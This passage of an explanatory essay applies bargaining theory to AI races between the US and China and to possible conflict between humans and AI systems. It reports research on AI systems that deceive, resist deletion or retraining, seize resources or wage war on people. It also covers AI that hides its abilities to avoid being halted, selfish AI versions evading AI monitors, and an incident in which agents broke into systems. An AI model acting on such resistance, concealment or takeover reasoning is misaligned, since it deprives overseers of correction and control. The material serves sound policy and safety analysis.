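### How quickly cheating must come to light

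In another version of the model, AGI may arrive in any round, and a country that sees its rival accelerate can punish it by accelerating permanently.

In the example with a shared harm of 1, both countries race if they choose only once. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each month, and we ignore any profits the countries make before then, neither gains by secretly accelerating as long as its rival notices within six months. The cheater is unlikely to win in that time, and afterwards it faces the dangers of an open race. If the monthly chance is 30%, the rival must notice within one month. A slowdown therefore becomes harder to police as AGI gets closer.

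Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is also easier if steady development earns more in the meantime than racing does. Companies that win customers by releasing better models sooner probably have an incentive to race instead.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is less hopeful about repeated dealings. In the basic model, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. Repeated rounds, powerful new weapons or the option of a preemptive strike make the rivalry worse. Growing shared dangers, such as misuse and loss of control, could still create conditions for cooperation. The two models give different results on whether repetition helps, but in both, a large enough shared danger can make cooperation possible.

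### Promising not to use a decisive lead

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a US promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if the United States gained a decisive strategic advantage. They are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, but rivals may expect one. The United States would continue developing AI under this promise, and no one would have to slow down.

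One obstacle to a lasting deal over AI is the size of the future shift in power. A penalty that would hurt the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made it far richer and stronger.

The other obstacle is that a government's aims may change. Elections bring in new leaders, and leaders who were sincere when they made a promise may become more ambitious once domination is within reach. China could trust the current American president and still fear the next one. Iran had the same worry when it asked for a guarantee that a later president would not abandon a revived nuclear agreement.

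### Which signals could work

Patell and Guest examine four kinds of costly signal:

- *Tied hands.* The president publicly vows to respect other countries' sovereignty and would lose reputation by breaking the vow. American voters might not mind, however, if breaking it seemed to benefit the United States.
- *Sunk costs.* The government spends money at the outset, for example on research into making AI systems obey published rules.
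- *Instalment costs.* The government commits itself to further spending of this kind, which it must pay whatever it does later.
- *Reducible costs.* The government gives something up now and recovers it only by behaving well.

Sunk costs work poorly here because an aggressive government has even more reason than a peaceful one to accept them. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 2, and an aggressive American government values domination at 10. A peaceful government would accept a sunk cost of up to 2 to reassure China, while an aggressive one would accept up to 12, because reassurance would also give it time to become dominant. No sunk cost would therefore show China which kind of government it faced. Instalment costs have the same weakness.

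A penalty that depends on later conduct can work, but in this example it must be at least 10. Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising than the other signals because these costs don't rely on voters or foreign governments to impose the penalty.

Their main example is to keep many American AI chips in a country that the United States has little control over. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. Because the chips would stay useful, the United States could leave them there indefinitely. If it instead handed over money for a fixed period, it could wait until the money was returned and then attack.

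The chips might still be worth too little to restrain a country that expected to dominate the world. The United States might also try to take them back by force. It would then have to strike the host and its main target at once, which is harder than striking either alone.

### Removing the option to attack

A "foreclosure guarantee", as Patell and Guest call it, would go further and make an attack impossible or extremely difficult. One example is an AI system that refuses to help design weapons for overpowering another country, even if its own government orders it to. Another is an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. A missile that stopped working if it entered a particular country's airspace would be easier to build, because it would need to detect only its own location, not who had started the war.

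A perfect guarantee would solve the commitment problem, since rivals would no longer have to care what a future president wanted. It would require several things that nobody can yet do:

- Developers can't reliably make AI systems refuse every forbidden request.
- Rivals would need proof that the United States had no other powerful AI systems or weapons without the restriction.
- An AI system that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could use to build them.
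- Each system would have to refuse to help build an unrestricted successor. Locking in a system's behaviour like this could also make it harder to correct mistakes in its goals.

The United States could take some weaker measures sooner. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before using force, but Patell and Guest point out that the wording would matter. A 2014 bill covered combat operations by members of the armed forces if the operations lasted, or the president expected them to last, more than a week. Similar wording might not cover an attack by AI-controlled weapons, which could involve no troops and end within hours.

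Such measures can also backfire. New rules for AI-derived weapons might reassure China about how the United States would use them, but China might also take the rules as a sign that the weapons were nearly finished.

Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint would be difficult if rivals were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it against them. They think it might be feasible with great political effort and technical breakthroughs, but that the United States would be very unlikely to accept the most drastic measures today. They are more optimistic about the situation they consider realistic, in which rivals are unsure about both American capabilities and intentions.

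The two-period example of preventive war shows why uncertainty helps prevent war. In that example, when expected losses from war were low, the declining state attacked if it saw more than a one-third chance of a decisive shift in power. Suppose China puts the chance of such a shift at 50% and is certain that the United States would exploit it. China would then attack. If American measures lower China's estimate of the chance of exploitation from 100% to 60%, the chance that the shift happens and is exploited falls to 30%. China then waits, even though it still thinks that a dominant United States would probably abuse its power.

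### Inspecting AI without exposing secrets

A slowdown or a promise of restraint would be more credible if each side could inspect the other's work. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, for two reasons. Civilian and military AI look almost identical, so inspectors would need access to code and internal systems to tell them apart. Both are also so widespread in the economy and the armed forces that this access would reveal much more than whether a country was keeping the agreement.

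Nuclear power is easier to inspect than AI because it is confined to a few specialised sites, where an inspector learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Inspecting a leading AI model might reveal how a company trained it, which data it used and how the armed forces planned to deploy it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals to create an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

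One proposal is for leading states and companies to form a cartel that would keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special chips and isolated networks, and require that the systems' decisions be explainable. The cartel would audit its members, and others would have to comply with its rules to get advanced military AI.

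Governments can make different uses of a technology easier to tell apart, as they did with rockets. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they had put missiles in hardened underground silos so that they could survive an attack, but still launched space rockets from above ground. This made the two much easier to distinguish, although neither government had made the change for the sake of arms control.

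Companies might join the cartel to keep their access to military customers. Vaynman and Volpe compare them to American chemical companies, which stood to lose $600 million a year if left outside the treaty banning chemical weapons. Governments could also share the costs of enforcement, as they do in the Kimberley Process, the international scheme to stop the sale of diamonds that finance wars.

The cartel's main weakness is that a watermark identifies only the systems a country declares, so a missing watermark doesn't prove that a system is civilian. Auditors would have to look for undeclared military systems, which brings back the problem of access.

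Vaynman and Volpe also limit their proposal to a world where cheating brings only a small, short-lived advantage and the first country to build AGI can't use it to eliminate its rivals. Under those conditions, a cartel could make ordinary competition in military AI less secretive, but it would offer little protection against the decisive shift in power that might provoke a preventive attack.

### The number of inspections in 1963

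The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same conflict between inspection and secrecy when they tried to ban nuclear tests. Scientists could not always tell the tremors of an underground test from those of an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. The Soviet government feared that the inspectors would spy.

On 19 December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy that the Soviet Union would accept two or three inspections a year, having previously refused any, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven.

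In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) stresses that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not the results of a technical calculation. Suppose 50 suspicious tremors occurred in a year and five were secret tests. Three inspections at random sites would have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. Seven would be a much stronger deterrent, but a determined cheater could still hope to escape detection.

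The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of a treaty, and they never agreed on a complete ban. Instead, they left out underground tests, which removed the need for inspections on each other's territory. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* says negotiators in Moscow then needed only 12 days. On 25 July 1963 they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both countries went on testing underground for decades.

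A partial deal on AI could likewise cover what governments can check from a distance. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would announce any training run that used more than a set amount of computing power. Large data centres and their power supplies are visible, and operators could keep tamper-evident records. Special chips might one day let operators prove how much computing they had done without revealing what they had computed. The agreement would give each government warning of its rival's progress but would not limit that progress.

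Even this modest arrangement might be hard to sustain. Better analysis of the records would catch more violations, but it would also reveal more about legitimate work. If the parties withheld details to protect secrets, opponents of the deal could point to the uncertainty and demand more inspections. Small training runs and new methods that need less computing could escape the rules, much as underground tests did.

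The country in the lead might not want to warn its rival about its training runs. Daley argues that giving warning appeals to both sides when neither expects a temporary lead to become permanent. If the leader expects a lasting monopoly, warning its rival would only help the rival respond. Daley adds that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

### What can stand in for trust

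A country that can't trust its rival can still make an attack less attractive. Mueller, writing in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, describes three ways to do this.

A country can *deny* an attacker success by hiding its data centres, protecting them or building spare capacity. These defences don't depend on anyone believing a threat or a promise. But the country must pay for them whether or not an attack comes, and a rival can look for whatever the country has left unprotected.

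A country can threaten to punish an attacker. This costs little extra for countries that already have powerful armed forces, and it should deter a large missile attack. The threat is less convincing against minor sabotage, because a rival may doubt that the victim would risk a major war in response, or may expect to escape blame. Setting out exactly which acts would bring retaliation makes the threat clearer but also shows the rival how far it can safely go.

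A country can also *reassure* its rival by making the future without a war look better. Mueller's examples include joint research, technology exchange and more openness about a country's aims. Reassurance matters because leaders who expect ruin if they wait may start a war they are likely to lose, as Japan's did when they attacked the United States in 1941. Rewards work best if they continue for as long as the rival behaves well, because a single reward gives it no reason to keep its word afterwards.

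These methods can conflict. A government might reassure its rival by leaving its data centres exposed to attack, but then it can't also protect them. Sharing technology may reduce hostility but also make the rival better able to attack. Spare capacity and better ways of tracing sabotage have fewer drawbacks, since neither makes a country much more threatening. But in the United States, private companies own most data centres and may resist paying for capacity they don't expect to need.

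Frelinger and Mueller build on the method of denial in a strategy they call "AGI Rideout", which draws on developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter its rivals' new military uses of AI, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. The aim is to avoid disaster however AI develops, while keeping as many options open as possible.

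Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes a similar combination. The United States and China would formally pledge not to attack each other's AI programmes. Mazarr accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so the United States would also gather better intelligence, avoid falling far behind and prepare society for AI-related attacks and accidents.

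This is nearly the reverse of mutual assured AI malfunction, in which the expectation of sabotage deters countries from seeking dominance. Mazarr argues that peace in the Cold War came from each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, not from a standing threat to strike first. The argument depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance leaves a rival helpless. If superintelligence arrived suddenly, a country might survive an attack on its data centres and still be unable to resist the other side's new weapons.

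Resilience deals with part of the commitment problem. It reduces what a country could gain by attacking, and countermeasures reduce what its rival could do with a lead. Neither makes an accident less likely if both countries keep racing.

### The talks between the United States and China

The two governments' steps so far deal mainly with misunderstanding, which is a problem of hidden information. In September 2026 they took up a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. If an accident like the July break-in by OpenAI's agents affected a Chinese power company, China would have to decide whether it was under attack. A quick message from Washington could help, but a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. Evidence, such as records of what the agents had done, would make the message more convincing.

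Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, discussed the subject in a speech in November. A speech can make a government's intentions clearer, which reduces the problem of hidden information. It also commits a government slightly more than a private assurance does, because others can quote it if the government breaks its word. But the commitment is still weak because, as Patell and Guest argue, Americans may not punish a leader for disappointing a foreign rival.

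The two governments also have an unwritten understanding, reached in Shenzhen, that humans should keep control of military decisions. It extends a November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding addresses the danger that automated systems will misread a situation or react to each other faster than people can intervene. It could also ease the fear of a sudden first strike.

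Human control doesn't prevent people from acting on false information. Humans were in control when a chatbot's mistake nearly led American troops to board a Chinese ship, although humans also stopped the operation. Without a written text, the two governments may also disagree about what counts as control. One might require an officer to approve every target, while the other might only require that an officer switched the system on. Neither can easily check what the other does, because an army could remove the need for human approval by changing its software.

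Neither government has agreed to slow down. These steps also do not limit what either country may build or bind the eventual winner of the race, so they do little to solve the commitment problem. An agreement to announce large training runs would go further, since each side would then have warning of a possible breakthrough. The governments would have to agree on how large a run must be to count and who may examine the records. The United States would also have to accept that giving China this warning was worth more than keeping its own progress secret.

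## Could humans and AI systems bargain instead of fighting?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining theory of war to a conflict between people and one or more AI systems with their own aims. War would destroy things that both sides want, so some deal should be better for both than fighting. But Goldstein thinks that people and AI systems would find it unusually hard to agree on a deal and keep to it.

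### Why a war might start

Goldstein makes three assumptions about the AI systems:

- *Their goals conflict with ours.* Developers reward behaviour in training, and a system may learn a goal they did not intend. More resources and freedom of action would help it to achieve almost any goal, and people want those things too.
- *They reason strategically.* They can predict how people will respond, plan around it and deceive.
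- *They are about as powerful as people.* Much weaker systems would pose little danger. Much stronger ones would have no more reason to bargain than a person has with ants.

AI systems would not need a government to fight humans. A single agent, many identical copies or a large company run by AI might be able to do so, and the conflict could resemble a civil war.

The first obstacle to a deal is a lack of information. Scores on AI tests can't be converted into the odds of winning a war between humans and AI systems, and nobody has fought one. Developers can't reliably read a system's plans from its inner workings, and systems often behave unexpectedly in new settings.

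Uncertainty alone need not prevent a deal, because both sides could be equally unsure who would win a war. But Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to disagree about their chances, partly because they may interpret the same evidence differently and partly because many people may assume that software can never win. People who are certain of victory would concede no more than they would lose by fighting, and an AI system that thought it had a fair chance of winning might refuse that offer.

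The second obstacle is commitment. AI systems improve, sometimes suddenly, as developers add computing power and data, and they may increasingly improve themselves. People would therefore expect any deal to favour the AI systems more over time. Two likely subjects of negotiation, an off switch and a right to self-improvement, would themselves shift power. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, add that no court could enforce a promise not to fight, because if one side broke it and won, there might be no court left and nobody to sue.

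A war might also be hard to limit. Countries sometimes spare cities or stop at a river because each expects the other to do the same. AI systems may have no civilians or territory to spare in return, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. In one of Goldstein's examples, a limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and a total war 0.1. A side that holds back alone gets nothing, while its opponent gets 0.3, so each should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

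Goldstein concludes that the usual pressures for peace between countries may not apply between humans and AI systems. Countries have long records of each other's conduct, grow fairly slowly and are similar enough to repay help or harm in kind. This is more a reason for doubt than a forecast, because some differences between AI systems and countries could make peace easier. For example, developers can copy an AI system and test it thousands of times, which a country cannot do with an enemy's army.

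Goldstein's remedies include better tests of military ability, limits on how fast AI improves, and a territory for AI systems, perhaps Antarctica, which would give both sides a recognisable border. Goldstein also suggests building AI systems so differently from each other that they struggle to act together. That would make an uprising less likely to succeed, but it could also leave nobody able to sign a deal for all the systems.

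### Giving AI systems the right to trade

Salib and Goldstein develop another remedy, letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them. Companies already have these rights by law. Their argument depends only on how AI systems behave, not on whether they are conscious.

Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. A company gains by deleting or retraining a system that spends some of its effort on its own goals, and the police and courts would back the company. The system therefore has reason to resist, and to see people in general as a threat. Fines or other penalties wouldn't deter it, because it already expects to be deleted or retrained.

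The table shows what each side gets in Salib and Goldstein's model. An "attack" by humans can mean shutting an AI system down, retraining it or taking total control of it. "Peace" means leaving the other side alone if AI systems have no rights, and trading with it if they do.

| Own choice / other side's choice | Without rights | With rights and lasting trade |
|---|---|---|
| Peace / peace | 3,000 | More than 5,000 |
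| Attack / peace | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Attack / attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Peace / attack | 0 | 0 |

Without rights, each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. Both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000.

A right not to be deleted would not reliably solve this, because anything it gives AI systems is taken from people. In the model, people get 5,000 from total control of a system that does not resist. To keep the peace, they would have to give up more than 1,000 of this so that the system prefers obeying to fighting. They would also need to have more than 3,000 left, so that they prefer this arrangement to leaving the system alone. If total control were worth only 3,999, they could not do both. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later.

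Trade can make both sides better off, and the argument for it has three steps:

1. Suppose an AI system offers to design a vaccine in return for computing time, and the exchange would be worth 3 to each side. A side that took the benefit without paying would get 5, so without a contract neither trusts the other, and each gets 1.
2. A court can enforce a contract this small. If damages cut the gain from cheating to 2, both sides keep their word and get 3.
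3. An attack can happen only once, but trade can continue. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than a successful surprise attack would bring.

The last step treats a gain in ten years' time as equal to one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally mean only that more exchanges are needed, but if the discount is steep enough, no number is enough. An endless series of exchanges worth 3 each is worth more than 5,000 today only if each counts for more than 99.94% of the one before. The two sides could therefore discount the future by up to about 20% a year if they traded daily, but by only about 3% if they traded weekly. The proposal works best if trade is frequent or very valuable.

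Even then, each side would want to attack if it expected the other to attack. If lasting trade is worth 6,000, a side should choose peace only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to choose peace too. If trade is worth 10,000, a 17% chance is enough.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while people can still control AI systems. Giving up some of that control would be a sacrifice, and so a credible signal that people intend to cooperate. They also argue that early rights pose little danger, because people would unite to override the rights if AI systems attempted a takeover. But an AI system has less reason to feel reassured by rights that people can easily withdraw.

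Some evidence from human conflicts supports the idea that trade makes peace more likely. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the traders in these studies did not expect the other side to become vastly more capable within a few years.

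### When the stronger side no longer needs to trade

Salib and Goldstein use the economic idea of comparative advantage to argue that an AI system could have reason to hire people even if it did every job better than they do. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of income. She does better to pay an accountant $300, even though the accountant is slower. An AI system short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers and save its chips for work it values more.

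The argument fails if the AI system is short of something that people need to live. If energy is scarce, for example, feeding and housing human workers uses up the resource the system most needs, and the system would gain by taking that energy for itself.

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks whether even a peaceful bargain would leave people better off than they were before AI. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, and a powerful AI could make that outcome worse for people than what they had before AI.

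The central result is that an AI that doesn't care about people will give them no more than the value of their cooperation plus the damage they could do. Suppose people need 20% of all resources to live as well as they did before AI, and can do the work the AI needs on that share. If the AI would lose half its output without them, any deal that gives people between 20% and 50% benefits both sides. If it would lose only 10%, it will give them at most 10%, and people end up worse off than before AI even though nobody fights.

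The threat of damage can improve the terms for people. If the AI would lose another 15% of its output in a conflict, it would concede up to 25%. But it would then be better off if people did not exist, so the arrangement would rest on deterrence rather than mutual benefit.

Intelligence alone does not end the partnership in this model. A brilliant AI that depended on people for half its output would still have reason to pay them. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that as AI grows more capable, it will depend less on people and any damage people can do will matter less. Robots that could run the whole supply chain for computing would remove much of that dependence.

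Once people have no such leverage, their welfare depends on how much the AI cares about them. Mohseni measures this as the weight that human welfare has in the AI's decisions, from 0 to 100%. In the example, if all the world's resources would produce 10 units of what the AI wants, the weight must be at least 76% in Mohseni's units. At 100 units, it must be at least 97%. Economic growth could offset this by reducing the share of resources people need. If they needed only 2%, the minimum weight would fall back to 76%. The claim that AI would need to be almost perfectly aligned with people therefore depends on the AI's demand for resources growing much faster than human needs shrink.

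Mohseni disagrees with Salib and Goldstein less than it first appears. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights won't restrain an AI that can win at almost no cost and gains nothing from trade. They write of that case, "We are dead either way." But they expect a long period before AI reaches that point, and think AI could extend that period by relieving shortages, for example by inventing fusion power. They also suggest a system that would cripple advanced chip production if AI attacked. In Mohseni's model, such a threat works only while the loss remains large compared with what the AI can produce.

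Another reply is that an AI that doesn't need people could leave them alone. Mohseni agrees, provided the AI can get what it wants without taking land, energy or materials from people or outbidding them for these resources.

#### Could rights speed up the shift in power?

AI systems could spend their earnings on chips, research, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that a system strong enough for this spending to matter would attack anyway if it had no rights, so at worst granting rights delays the conflict. They concede that the delay could turn a war people might win into one they would certainly lose. To prevent this, they would forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight and require them to disclose how they use computing power. Fines could enforce these duties once the systems had assets to lose.

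This reply depends on the payoffs in the first column of the table. If people and AI systems could live in peace without rights, extra wealth might create a new danger. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs are possible and say they chose the hardest case to solve.

People might also halt AI development because they fear the coming shift, even if both sides would gain from continuing. Mohseni shows that a policy of halting any highly capable system can backfire. If hiding its abilities is easy enough, every such system has reason to do so, including one that means well. People then can't learn what they need to know from tests.

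#### What if an AI system's aims change?

A contract offers little security if developers retrain the AI system that signed it, or replace it with one that has different goals. Companies face a milder version of this problem when their managers change, and courts solve it by holding the company to its contracts. The law could similarly attach an AI system's debts to its property, whichever version of the system controls that property. This would work only while courts could seize the property.

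Competition between versions is harder to control. In another part of Mohseni's model, versions that keep more resources spread faster. If caring versions leave people 20% of their resources, selfish versions will take over unless their expected penalty is at least 20%. A 50% chance of detection with a 40% penalty would be just enough. If AI systems do the monitoring, detection gets worse as selfish versions spread among the monitors.

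### Bargaining between AI systems

AI systems may also bargain with each other on behalf of different people, companies or governments, for example over a legal settlement or a share of computing power. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a forum post, describes how such talks could fail between capable agents, even if neither has private information and every commitment is believable. The talks can fail because the agents commit themselves too firmly, whereas the theory of war often attributes failed bargaining to the parties' inability to commit.

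Before negotiating, each agent can commit to a rule, such as never accepting less than half. If one has committed to demanding 50% and the other 70%, they cannot agree. Each then does whatever it had planned to do if the talks failed, which may mean fighting.

Suppose two agents must divide 100 units, and each can either lock in a demand for 70 or stay flexible. If both stay flexible, they get 50 each. If only one commits, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. If both commit, they fight and get 20 each. An agent does better on average by committing if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will stay flexible. If both put that chance at 50%, both commit and get 20 each, even though each reasoned correctly from its wrong guess about the other.

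The agents could avoid this by making their commitments conditional on each other's. For example, an agent might accept an equal split from any agent whose rule also allows one. But an agent that waits to see what its rival does gives the rival a reason to commit first. It might therefore refuse to learn about its rival's commitments, to show that an early demand cannot influence it. If both agents do this, they may commit to incompatible demands without knowing it.

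A reader commenting on the post suggests reducing the damage from a clash. Two agents that each demand 51% could impose limited penalties on each other and end up with 47% each, instead of losing everything. The post also lists rules for renegotiating when demands conflict. Such rules can make clashes less damaging but give agents more reason to risk them. If renegotiation raised the payoff after a clash from 20 to 25 in the example, committing to 70 would be the better choice whenever the chance of meeting a flexible agent was above 20%, instead of above 33%.

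Developers could instead publish rules requiring their agents to bargain impartially, and let outsiders check that the agents follow them. The people an agent represents may resist this, because they would do best if every other agent were fair and their own demanded more. The model covers only two agents at a time and leaves out reputation. If agents dealt with many others and could see how each had behaved before, an agent with a record of extreme demands could lose future deals.
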